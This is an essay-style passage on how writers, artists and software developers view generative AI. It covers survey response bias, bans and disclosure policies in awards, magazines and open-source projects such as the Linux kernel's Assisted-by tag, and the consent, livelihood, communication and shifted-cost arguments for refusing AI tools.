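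A survey's subject also affects who responds. The organisers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), warned that developers who already use and care about AI were more likely to fill it in. Surveys of artists are more likely to attract critics of AI. Jiang and colleagues presented their survey as a study of effects on the workplace, which they admit may have drawn more people with strong and negative views. In its invitation to *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a 2026 British survey, the Association of Illustrators lists reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation before asking any questions. It also explains that it will use the answers as evidence for decision-makers, which gives illustrators who like AI little reason to continue.

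About 600 of the 3,000 members of the photographers' association replied, and 58% of them, or 348 people, said they had lost work to AI. The true share among all members would be 12% if none of those who did not reply had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but a margin of error like the ±3 points that GDC quotes does not cover this uncertainty, because it measures only chance variation in a random sample.

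The artists' near-unanimity is harder to attribute to uneven participation, but still possible. If 90% of all professional artists dislike generative AI, those who dislike it would have to be eleven times as likely to take part as the rest to produce the survey's 99%. Recruitment through like-minded friends could produce such a difference. A smaller difference could explain the figure for use. Even if only 60% of artists never used AI, a survey would find that 85% never did if non-users were about four times as likely to respond.

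*How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools for making images, places 41% of creative workers in a "pragmatic middle", and 86% of that group say AI has been positive for their work. That makes at least 35% of Adobe's sample positive about AI's effect on their work, whereas only 1% of the artists in Jiang's survey did not say they disliked AI. The two surveys asked different questions of differently defined groups, but a good deal of such a wide gap must come from differences in who was willing to answer each survey.

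### Why the groups differ

Part of the gap between developers and writers comes from the questions they were asked. Stack Overflow asks developers about tools in their own work, while GDC asks about the effect on an industry. Gotham Ghostwriters asked both kinds of question. Of the writers who use AI, 74% said it made them more productive, but only a quarter of all the professionals surveyed thought it was good for the profession. Developers might also answer more negatively if Stack Overflow asked about their profession. When GDC asked people across the games industry the same question, the share of programmers who were negative was only five percentage points lower than the share of artists. This counts against the theory that programmers like AI because of the nature of code, although games may be a special case after two years of heavy layoffs.

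The usual version of that theory is that programmers can check what they get. They can run the code, and a test will often reveal a mistake within seconds. This fits the 48% who trust AI output when they can easily verify it. But in 2025, 66% of developers complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code took more time. The theory also doesn't explain why nearly all novelists reject using AI to generate prose, which they can judge by reading, and object least to using it to look up facts, where a plausible error is easy to miss. They seem to be protecting the part of the job they regard as their own. Most developers already let a model write code, perhaps because many of them care more about having a working program than about writing it themselves.

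Within a profession, who gains from the tools is a better guide to attitudes. In games, managers use AI more than the staff below them. Among the freelancers surveyed by Gotham Ghostwriters, 25% of advanced users said AI had raised their income, compared with 1% of non-users. But even among advanced users, more reported a fall in income (31%) than a rise. Some of the productivity gain may go to managers and clients, since 37% of advanced users said they now expected more work in the same time. Gotham also found a strong correlation (0.7) between use and favourable attitudes, and advises reluctant writers to use AI more, but the direction of cause is uncertain. People who already like a tool use it more, and the professions that use AI most, such as marketing, may pay better anyway.

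Writers and artists often object that AI companies trained their models on creative work without permission. Some 59% of the British novelists said they knew that models had learned from their work, and 79% of Gotham's professionals thought such training unfair. The grievance is real, but it doesn't distinguish the groups well, because developers are in a similar position and most of them still like the tools. Chatbots draw on answers that developers wrote for Stack Overflow, often without credit. Many writers also approve of AI despite the grievance. Among advanced users, 58% called the training unfair and 57% called AI good for the profession, so at least 15% believe both. Many authors object to the terms of training rather than to training itself. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* covers 13,574 members of a British society that collects royalties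 for authors, and reports that most would accept training on their books with permission (91%) and fair payment (96%).

Fear for income matches the differences between professions more closely. In 2025, 64% of developers told Stack Overflow that they did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, while 51% of British novelists thought it likely to replace their work entirely. But developers have grown less secure. More than a quarter of respondents to Devographics' 2026 survey thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and opinions of AI in that survey were correspondingly mixed. In games, 28% of workers had lost a job in the previous two years. Companies cited AI or automation for only 6% of recent layoffs, but workers who have just been through layoffs may still expect AI to cause more.

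However, fear of AI does not reliably stop people from using it. In the Society of Authors' survey, translators had lost the most work and used AI the most. Illustrators had also lost work, but they used it least. About a quarter of the professionals Gotham surveyed had considered giving up their careers because of AI, and the share was almost the same among advanced users (22%) and non-users (24%). It differed much only among fiction authors, at 9% of users and 26% of non-users. Translators whose clients now send them machine drafts to correct may have to use AI to keep any work, whatever they think of it.

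## Bans, conditions and permissions set by professional bodies

Unlike surveys of individuals, rules show what a profession's organisations are willing to defend in public. A ban excludes work that a model produced, and the strictest bans exclude any work that a model helped with. Conditional permission allows AI-assisted work if the contributor meets extra requirements, such as disclosing the use of AI, reviewing the output or taking responsibility for it. Unconditional permission holds AI-assisted work to the same standard as any other. The best-known rules for fiction and art are bans, whereas most software projects with a written policy allow AI on conditions.

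### Writing and art

The Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's film and television writers, settled for conditions on the use of AI in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike. The union's summary states that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". AI-generated text also did not count as source material, so a studio could not give a writer a chatbot's draft and then use it to reduce the writer's credit. Writers could use AI if the company consented, but the company could not make them use it. The company also had to tell writers if any material it gave them was machine-generated, whereas most disclosure rules require the writer to inform the publisher.

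Fiction magazines were less accommodating. Machine-written stories forced Clarkesworld to close to submissions in February 2023. When it reopened a month later, it refused work "written, developed, or assisted by these tools" and threatened offenders with a permanent ban. This rule is stricter than the British Human Authored scheme, which allows writers to brainstorm with a chatbot.

In December 2025 the Nebula Awards, which American science fiction and fantasy writers give to their peers, went from restricting the use of language models to banning it. The association that runs the awards first announced that works written entirely by a model were ineligible, and that authors who had used one at any point must disclose it and let the voters decide. After members objected, the board apologised and rewrote the rule. It now excludes works that a model wrote "either wholly or partially", and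 disqualifies nominees who disclose having used one during the writing process.

The Pulitzer Prizes for journalism, by contrast, allow entrants to use AI if they disclose it. This rule has applied since the 2024 competition, when two winners disclosed that they had used machine learning to search police files and satellite pictures. The Nebula rules differ largely because Nebula voters were judging prose.

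San Diego Comic-Con, a large convention for comics and popular culture, used to let artists display AI-generated pictures in its art show if the pictures were not for sale. In January 2026, after artists complained, it barred material made wholly or partly by AI.

### Software projects

Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers, in force since 2022, is unusually old and broad for software. Most other rules come from open-source projects, which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes. On GitHub, the main site for such work, these proposals are called pull requests. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, review them and decide whether to accept them.

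The table quotes some of these rules. Most of the quotations appear in *To Ban or not to Ban?* by Yang, He and Zhou (2026) or *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* by Hora and Robbes (2026). The Gentoo rule comes from *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, a catalogue of policies on the blog codenote.

| Type | Project | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Gentoo, a version of Linux | Nothing "created with the assistance of" AI language tools |
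| Ban | NetBSD, an operating system | Generated code is "presumed to be tainted code" |
| Ban | QEMU, which simulates computer hardware | "DECLINE any contributions" believed to include generated content |
| Conditions | Ghostty, a terminal program | "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed" |
| Conditions | llama.cpp, which runs language models | AI may be used "solely in an assistive capacity" |
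| Conditions | CloudNativePG, a database tool | "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer" |
| No special terms | Cypress, a testing tool | "We do not restrict or require disclosure of AI usage" |
| No special terms | curl, which transfers data | Duties apply "independent if AI is used or not" |

NetBSD bans generated code unless its core group approves it in writing beforehand. Gentoo's ban also covers bug reports and forum posts, but it applies only to contributions to Gentoo itself. Gentoo still distributes the Linux kernel, whose developers use AI, so its users run AI-assisted code. Fedora, another version of Linux, instead allows AI if contributors take responsibility for the output and declare any substantial generated content that they leave unchanged, according to codenote.

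The Zig programming language project bans language models from bug reports and pull requests. It also left GitHub for a rival site, Codeberg. Yang and colleagues report that the project expected "fewer violations" there, because GitHub promotes its own AI tools to people filing reports. Ghostty is written in Zig but accepts AI-assisted code.

Ghostty's conditions have become much stricter. In August 2025 the project asked contributors only to disclose their use of AI. By January 2026 the number of bad pull requests had risen about tenfold, and the project began to reject AI-assisted changes unless they addressed an issue its maintainers had already accepted. In February it required newcomers to introduce themselves "in your own words, not written by AI" and find somebody to vouch for them before submitting any code. Its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI heavily and says the policy is not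 against AI.

The LLVM project, which develops tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but bars programs that submit changes without a person's approval. It also bans the use of AI on "good first issues", the easy tasks it reserves for beginners.

Mozilla.ai's *any-llm* project accepts code written with any amount of AI, but asks contributors to declare their use by ticking one of three boxes: no AI, AI for drafting or refactoring, or fully AI-generated. In *AI Generated Code Isn’t Cheating* (2026), the company explains that reviewers hesitate to criticise code as machine-written because they might offend someone who wrote it by hand. Once they know AI was used, they can suggest better prompts. The project also asks contributors to answer reviewers' questions themselves rather than paste them into a chatbot.

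### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

Linux kernel developers tried to make disclosure part of the permanent record. A developer who changes the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, saves the change as a "commit" with a message explaining it. A commit trailer is a line at the end of that message, in a fixed format that software can search for. One trailer, "Signed-off-by", names the person who certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that they have the right to submit the code.

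The kernel's AI policy arose from a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and was published with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developer Sasha Levin had promised to write the rules down without promising to enforce them. They introduced another trailer, with this example:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

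The example "Assisted-by" line originally named an AI tool, the model behind it and two programs that check code for errors. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model, because naming it gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the proposal and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* then became "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse".

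The shorter tag still didn't show what the model had done. One developer suggested adding notes such as "[design, codegen, tests]". In the mailing-list thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, another asked how much help from a model should require the tag, and contrasted a patch that a model wrote in one attempt with one that a person had carefully reviewed. Hora and Robbes found policies in other projects that require disclosure of "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use without defining those words.

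Maintainers also disagreed about what the tag was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, at first opposed removing it because it was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintains. Another maintainer used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but needed only a readable note when the patch arrived, not a tag.

The kernel's maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). By then Kroah-Hartman supported removing it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming version carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the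 rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

Slashdot's headline overstates the change. Maintainers still want to know how somebody made a patch, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN that the critical personal blog LPAR quotes in *Corporate Linux* (2026). They suggested putting the information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. LPAR objects that reviewers would then learn about the AI, but somebody who traced a fault to the same code years later might not.

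The Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag, but it allows only a human to sign off a contribution. That person must review all the generated code and take "full responsibility" for it. Anyone who uses AI to look for bugs must try to reproduce each non-trivial bug, write a fix, and disclose anything they could not test.

### Three counts of policies

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers, covers 87 organisations and found that 72 had formal policies. Most of those policies permit AI-assisted contributions. Bans were at first mostly in low-level software such as operating systems, but have since spread to game engines and desktop programs, including the image editor GIMP. Even strict projects often make exceptions for documentation and translations. RedMonk began with 32 organisations and added more as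 readers wrote in, so its sample leans towards projects whose policies people had noticed.

Yang and colleagues searched the 800 most popular code repositories on GitHub and found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI. Links from those rules led them to 30 more. Of the 67 projects, they classed 40 as setting AI-specific conditions, 14 as prohibitionist, and 13 as "quality-first", meaning that they apply their ordinary standards whether or not a contributor used AI. The researchers warn that these figures do not estimate how common each approach is, because they went looking for projects with rules.

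Projects classed as conditional can also have partial bans. Yang and colleagues found that 93% of the prohibitionist projects and 43% of the conditional ones exclude some kind of AI-generated material, such as unverified security reports. Together these are about 30 of the 67 projects, twice as many as are classed as prohibitionist.

Hora and Robbes come closest to measuring how common the rules are. They searched the contribution guidelines and AI policy files of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and were active in 2026. Only 118 had a policy on AI. Of these, 60 welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them without encouragement and 26 discouraged them. Across all 118 policies, 60 required disclosure and 88 required a human to oversee the work.

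Some of these categories are loose. The 26 discouraging policies include both Mastodon's, which does "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and PostgREST's, under which they are "expressly forbidden". The policies counted as requiring disclosure include one from Electron that only encourages it. The share of policies with a compulsory rule is therefore probably a little below the reported 51%.

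Fewer than 3% of these popular projects had a policy that even discouraged AI, and the researchers found no policy for 88%. These figures contradict *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), which describes most open-source projects as having banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Smaller projects, where one volunteer may do all the reviewing, could be stricter.

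### What the rules protect

Reviewers' time is the most common concern. RedMonk judged that most policies give reviewers' workload and code quality priority over copyright. A model can produce a long change in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Careful presentation is no longer a sign of careful work. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security tool, described AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

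The problem of unchecked reports was especially serious for curl, which paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. According to codenote, about one report in six was valid in 2024, but fewer than one in twenty were during 2025. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards, which removed the financial incentive to report invented flaws. It did not ban AI, and a researcher working with an AI tool had found more than 100 real bugs in its code.

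Other projects save reviewers' time by limiting pull requests. llama.cpp allows a new contributor only one open pull request at a time, and the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every pull request from outsiders. These measures don't require anyone to identify AI text, but they also restrict careful human newcomers. Reviewers may also quit. One who checked changes to the Linux kernel's memory management stepped down because AI patches wasted so much time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

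Projects disagree most sharply about legal safety. QEMU and the Linux kernel both require contributors to certify the DCO, but they apply it to code from a model in opposite ways. QEMU's maintainers argue that nobody can honestly certify such code, because its copyright and licence status is unsettled. The kernel's maintainers let a person certify it after checking that it complies with the licence. If QEMU's view is right, contributors to a single version of Linux wrongly certified at least the 1,850 or so commits that carried the tag. No court has settled the matter. LWN reports that kernel developers fear a repeat of the SCO case, in which a company spent years in court claiming that Linux contained its code.

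LPAR raises a different legal danger. American law does not protect generated code, so the blog argues that mixing it invisibly into the kernel will make the kernel's licence, the GPL, unenforceable. The GPL requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code, and it relies on copyright to be enforceable. The blog overstates the danger, because copyright still covers the parts that people wrote, and people wrote most of the kernel before language models existed. But the owner of a mostly generated component might struggle to enforce the licence for that component alone, and the tag would have helped to show which parts were affected.

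Competitions have to be fair between entrants, which matters less to a software project because a maintainer can accept two good patches, while a prize for best novel usually goes to one book. If someone can use a model to produce a polished novel in a fortnight, a writer who spent three years on one may reasonably object to being ranked against it. The Hollywood agreement instead protected writers' credit and their freedom to refuse AI tools.

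Some rules protect the training of newcomers, and these can come from people who like AI. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* reports that Kroah-Hartman has used an AI-assisted tool to find bugs in the kernel. But in August 2026 he barred AI patches from the kernel's "staging" area, which is full of simple clean-up tasks. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026), he argued that using a model there defeats "the whole purpose of it existing in the first place". The only exception, he wrote in a post as gregkh, is for security fixes that the contributor has tested on the actual hardware. LLVM has a rule on beginners' tasks for the same reason. A model could finish such tasks quickly, but the projects keep them so that people can learn.

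### Bans that nobody can enforce

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, rejects rules of the form "you can't use tools for X". He compared them to banning compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, to make programmers prove they understand their work. He wants contributors to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a compiler, may add mistakes or somebody else's code. In October 2026, for example, he submitted changes that Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction, and reviewers found a flaw in how the code handled simultaneous operations.

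A more general objection is that an unenforceable ban punishes only honest people. Nobody can reliably prove afterwards that a model wrote a piece of code or prose, so a dishonest contributor can use AI and say nothing. An honest one has to give up a useful tool, or admit to using it and be rejected. The Nebula rule is the clearest example, because it disqualifies an author who admits to using a model but might have won by lying. Compulsory disclosure has the same weakness wherever reviewers treat disclosed work less favourably. Torvalds made a related point in January 2026, when he said that the kernel's documentation was "for good actors", since people who send in careless AI patches would not read it.

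Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, replied in the October debate that clear expectations are still necessary even if some contributors ignore them. The evidence against the tag partly supports him. Many people had left the tag out because they did not know about it, and some would presumably have included it if told. But they had missed the kernel's rule even though it was public, so a project that relies on honesty must also ask contributors directly. NewPipe, an Android video app, does this with a checkbox on its bug report and feature request forms that asks people to confirm they did not generate the text with AI.

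Defenders of bans also point out that a rule can be useful without catching everyone. Yang and colleagues note that a rule lets maintainers close an obviously generated pull request without debating AI each time. The developer of the game Mindustry threatens to block anyone who submits large amounts of code that is "obviously written by AI". Such a rule catches careless people, who cause much of the extra work, although a maintainer may sometimes accuse someone who wrote the code by hand. codenote regards the bans as cultural signals that make it less socially acceptable to submit bad AI work. That disapproval also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI.

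How much undetected AI use matters depends on what the rule is for. If a project wants to save reviewers' time, a good patch that goes undetected does little harm, because a competent person has already checked it. If the project fears copyright claims, the same patch carries the full legal risk, although a ban may help the project show that it did not knowingly accept the code. In a competition, an undetected cheat can take the prize from an honest entrant. The objection that some AI use goes undetected is therefore strongest against the rules of awards and weakest against those of projects that mainly want fewer bad submissions.

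Software projects can avoid much of the problem by testing things other than who wrote the code. Ghostty requires contributors to be able to explain their changes without help from AI, and the image-processing library Kornia requires them to include their test results. These checks aren't secure, since a contributor can ask a model for the explanation too, but failed tests and useless answers give a maintainer grounds for rejection without having to prove who wrote the code. Fiction editors can likewise reject a bad story without proving its origin, but they have no comparable test for a good one, because a writer who can discuss every sentence of a story may still not have written it.

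## The arguments for refusing generative AI and the replies

People who refuse to use generative AI usually give at least one of four reasons: AI companies trained their models on other people's work without asking, the output takes income from writers and artists, a machine has nothing to communicate, and output that is easy to produce leaves other people with the work of judging it. A reply may refute one of these arguments without answering the others.

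### Consent

The composer Ed Newton-Rex is the best-known advocate of the consent argument. In 2023 he resigned from the company Stability AI because it defended training on copyrighted work without permission, and in 2024 he organised a protest statement that tens of thousands of creative workers signed. As a case for refusing the tools, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies trained their models on people's work without permission.
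2. This wronged those people.
3. Anyone who uses such a model takes part in the wrong.
4. People should not take part in a wrong of this kind.

The leading models fit the first premise. In the lawsuit Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup noted that the company had taken at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Anthropic also cut millions of printed books from their bindings, scanned them and threw the paper away. It had obtained those copies legally, but it did not ask their authors for permission either.

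Whether this wronged anyone is partly a legal question, and American courts have disagreed. They ask whether the copying was fair use, which doesn't require permission. The answer depends partly on how far the new use transforms the work and how it affects the work's market. Ross Intelligence's AI tool for searching legal materials competed with Thomson Reuters' own, and a judge rejected the fair use defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, as Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. But in June 2025 two judges found in the same week that training a language model was fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but not on its library of pirated books. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors who sued had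 not shown that machine-written books would hurt their sales.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, which implies roughly 500,000 books. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. The deal sets no precedent on training, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. It therefore supports the second premise only for piracy.

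A federal appeals court heard the Ross case on 11 June 2026, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026). In April the same court had refused to stop the company UpCodes from using copyrighted technical standards, because it considered the use transformative. Robertson warns in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (2026) that the precedent may be hard to apply to AI.

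Training on writers' work without their consent might be wrong even if a court found it lawful. The usual reply to this moral objection is that human writers also learn by reading, without asking permission. Newton-Rex and others answer that a person who reads a thousand novels can't then produce ten thousand competing ones. If that is the difference that matters, much of the wrong comes from the competition, and the consent argument depends on the livelihood argument more than its supporters tend to admit.

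The third premise is the weakest. A subscription gives an AI company money and a reason to train its next model, so a subscriber arguably supports the practice. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer pays the company nothing and benefits only from copying that has already happened. If benefiting counts as taking part, hardly any published author can avoid it. Friedman (2026) reports in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that every major publisher already uses AI in its normal operations. For people to be able to live by the premise, it would need a threshold for what counts as taking part, and advocates have not agreed on one.

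The consent argument gives no reason to refuse models whose developers had permission for their training data. Newton-Rex founded an organisation, Fairly Trained, that certifies such models. Anyone who would still refuse a model when every contributor had agreed must have another reason. Most of the British authors who were asked said they would accept training on their books with permission and payment, so a licence would resolve their objection. It might not resolve an individual artist's, though. Adobe trained its image generator largely on pictures in its stock library, under general terms that contributors had accepted before the generator existed, and some of them objected that they had never agreed to this use.

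### Livelihood

In an open letter to AI companies in July 2023, the Authors Guild warned of a market flooded with mediocre machine-written books. More than 10,000 writers signed the letter.

1. Generative AI lets people produce books at almost no cost.
2. These books compete with human-written ones for limited sales and attention.
3. Human authors therefore earn less.
4. People should not use tools that damage others' livelihoods in this way.

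The predicted effect, called market dilution, is a fall in the sales and attention the average work receives because many cheap substitutes enter the market. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for it among self-published romance, fantasy, crime and other genre fiction on Amazon. They took e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, left out those with practically no sales, and drew a random sample spread across genres and release dates. This gave them 14,419 books with usable daily sales data, supplied by a large publisher and running to June 2026.

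The researchers obtained the full text of each book and ran each chapter through the detector Pangram, which labels one stretch of text at a time. A book's score is the percentage of stretches that Pangram did not label as human-written. None of the books had a disclosure about whether it contained AI-generated text. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

| Text flagged by the detector | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
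|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On these figures, the average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But such books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The best-selling one brought in $643,000, and eight titles under a single author name made $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. So the second premise holds, at least in this market.

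The headline figures for the third premise are that, between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contains no books from before 2023. It therefore starts almost empty and then fills up with ageing titles, which usually sell less than new ones. If 100 novels came out every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one, then by the thirteenth quarter the number of selling titles would have grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, although no author would be any worse off.

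Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing books at the same age, counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days. Revenue per selling book rose for 2024 releases but fell below the 2023 level for 2025 releases. It fell in seven of eight genres even among books with no AI text, so poor-selling AI books cannot be the only reason the average fell. It rose 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre AI had reached latest and least.

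Dilution would produce that pattern, but the data are observational. Genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and one exception among eight is weak evidence against a general slump. More people may also have written novels by hand. The researchers describe their comparisons as associations.

These findings also depend on how accurately Pangram sorts the books. Its published false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, is only 0.04%. Missed machine text is the bigger worry. In a 2025 experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that an earlier version of Pangram caught 97% of ordinary chatbot prose but only 3% of prose from a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a single author's books. If the "no AI text" group includes novels like that, part of its falling revenue may come from machine-written books.

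The researchers also counted rare expressions, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They defined these as strings of at least five words that occur in no more than five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such strings made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the top 50 without any and 19% in a set of prize-winning or nominated novels. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a model copied any particular book.

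Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, studied mostly how the same flood of new books affects readers. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained detectable AI text. That share is much higher than in the sample of genre fiction, partly because they included non-fiction and books that hardly anyone bought. They used the number of ratings as their main measure of how much a book was read.

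Average use fell, but readers don't choose average books. If the number of new books rises from 1,000 to 2,000 and their quality stays the same, the hundredth-best book improves. If average quality falls, the hundredth-best book may be better or worse, depending on which change has the larger effect. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026) reports that books ranked below the top 100 in a category and month got better, while the top 100 showed no significant change.

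The estimate of readers' gains from AI has shrunk with each revision of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. In January 2026, the paper suggested that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 25% to 50%. By May the estimate was 5% to 10%, and the latest version reports only a modest gain.

Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors who were already publishing before chatbots have kept up their output of books without AI. This is consistent with the finding that revenue fell, because novelists can write as many books as before and earn less from each. The data also strengthen the case for dilution in one respect. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) reports that authors with weak past sales were much more likely to adopt AI. Their move to AI should have raised average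 revenue among the authors who continued without it, but that average fell.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) found a similar trade-off in an online image marketplace, where AI images crowded out the production of other images, while variety and quality increased.

One objection to the fourth premise is that competition often lowers people's incomes without wronging them, as cheap self-publishing did to some authors before AI. Under copyright law, too, competition without copying isn't infringement. Chhabria treated dilution as important because the competing books come from models that had copied the authors' work. But a moral argument need not follow the law. Someone who thinks it bad to put novelists out of work, however the model was trained, has a reason to refuse even a fully licensed model, which would flood the market just as effectively. One writer's refusal keeps only a few books off the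 market, though, so the argument is a better case for collective rules than for individual refusal.

### Communication

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 essay for The New Yorker. He argues that art comes from making many choices. A story of ten thousand words takes about ten thousand choices, whereas a short prompt contains few, so the model has to fill in the rest from other writers' work. He also argues that language is communication, which requires an intention to communicate.

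1. People read literature partly for contact with a person who chose the words in order to tell them something.
2. A model has no such intention.
3. AI-generated text therefore can't give readers what they want from literature.
4. Writers should not offer it to them as literature.

Readers who aren't told which texts are human-written mostly don't prefer them, which counts against the claim that readers can sense when the person is missing. The newest large test is *Bot or Not* (August 2026), by researchers at Villanova University. In the first experiment, each participant read one short story, by a person or by ChatGPT, with a label that was sometimes false. The 1,682 readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), although a "human" label raised the ratings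 of any story. About 900 other people read both kinds and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Self-described experts on AI did better than chance, but self-described experts on literature did not, according to Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result from a quiz on his blog that used eight stories of about 350 words each, some by award-winning authors. Readers couldn't reliably identify the machine's stories and preferred them, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

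Readers trained in creative writing are less likely than others to prefer a chatbot's prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, and three chatbots, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which. Judging the quality of the writing, 28 readers with creative writing training chose the chatbot's passage about 27% of the time, going by the published odds ratio, while 516 other college-educated readers chose it about 57% of the time.

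The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, at a median cost of $81 each. After this, trained readers preferred the machine's writing 58% of the time, and other readers preferred it 70% of the time. The first result therefore seems to have come from the chatbots' habits, such as overusing clichés, rather than from the lack of a human writer. The models dated from 2024, so today's may do better without fine-tuning.

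Chiang's defenders have two good replies. The first is that all these texts are very short, whereas a novel has to stay coherent over ten hours of reading. The second, more fundamental reply is that a blind test hides who wrote the text, which is the fact that is supposed to matter. Suppose someone receives a beautiful letter from an old friend and later learns that a stranger forged it. The letter reads the same, and may be better written than anything the friend could manage, but it was never contact with the friend. Readers may still want a person to have written what they read, even though the experiments refute the idea that they can feel a human presence in prose.

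This defence is limited, because if the contact makes no difference that readers can detect, its value depends on how the text was produced, and people differ in how much they care about that. Much reading also has nothing to do with contact. Someone looking up a drug dose wants the right number, and many thriller readers want to know who did it. An essay published by The Booker Prizes imagines a machine-written novel winning the prize under a pseudonym, after which readers generate their own novels on demand, an arrangement that would suit the thriller reader better than the person with the letter.

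The second premise is also weaker when a person steers the model. Chiang himself accepts that extensive selection can amount to art, citing the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. A novelist who rejects forty versions of a paragraph and rewrites the forty-first has also made many choices and may well intend to communicate something. The argument applies mainly to asking for a story and publishing whatever comes back.

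### Shifted cost

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, has become the best-known advocate of the fourth argument, although he objects to careless use of AI rather than to AI itself.

1. Generative AI makes plausible text and code almost free to produce.
2. Judging it still takes skilled people a lot of time.
3. People who submit AI output therefore push a cost onto others.
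4. They should not impose that cost on people who have not agreed to bear it.

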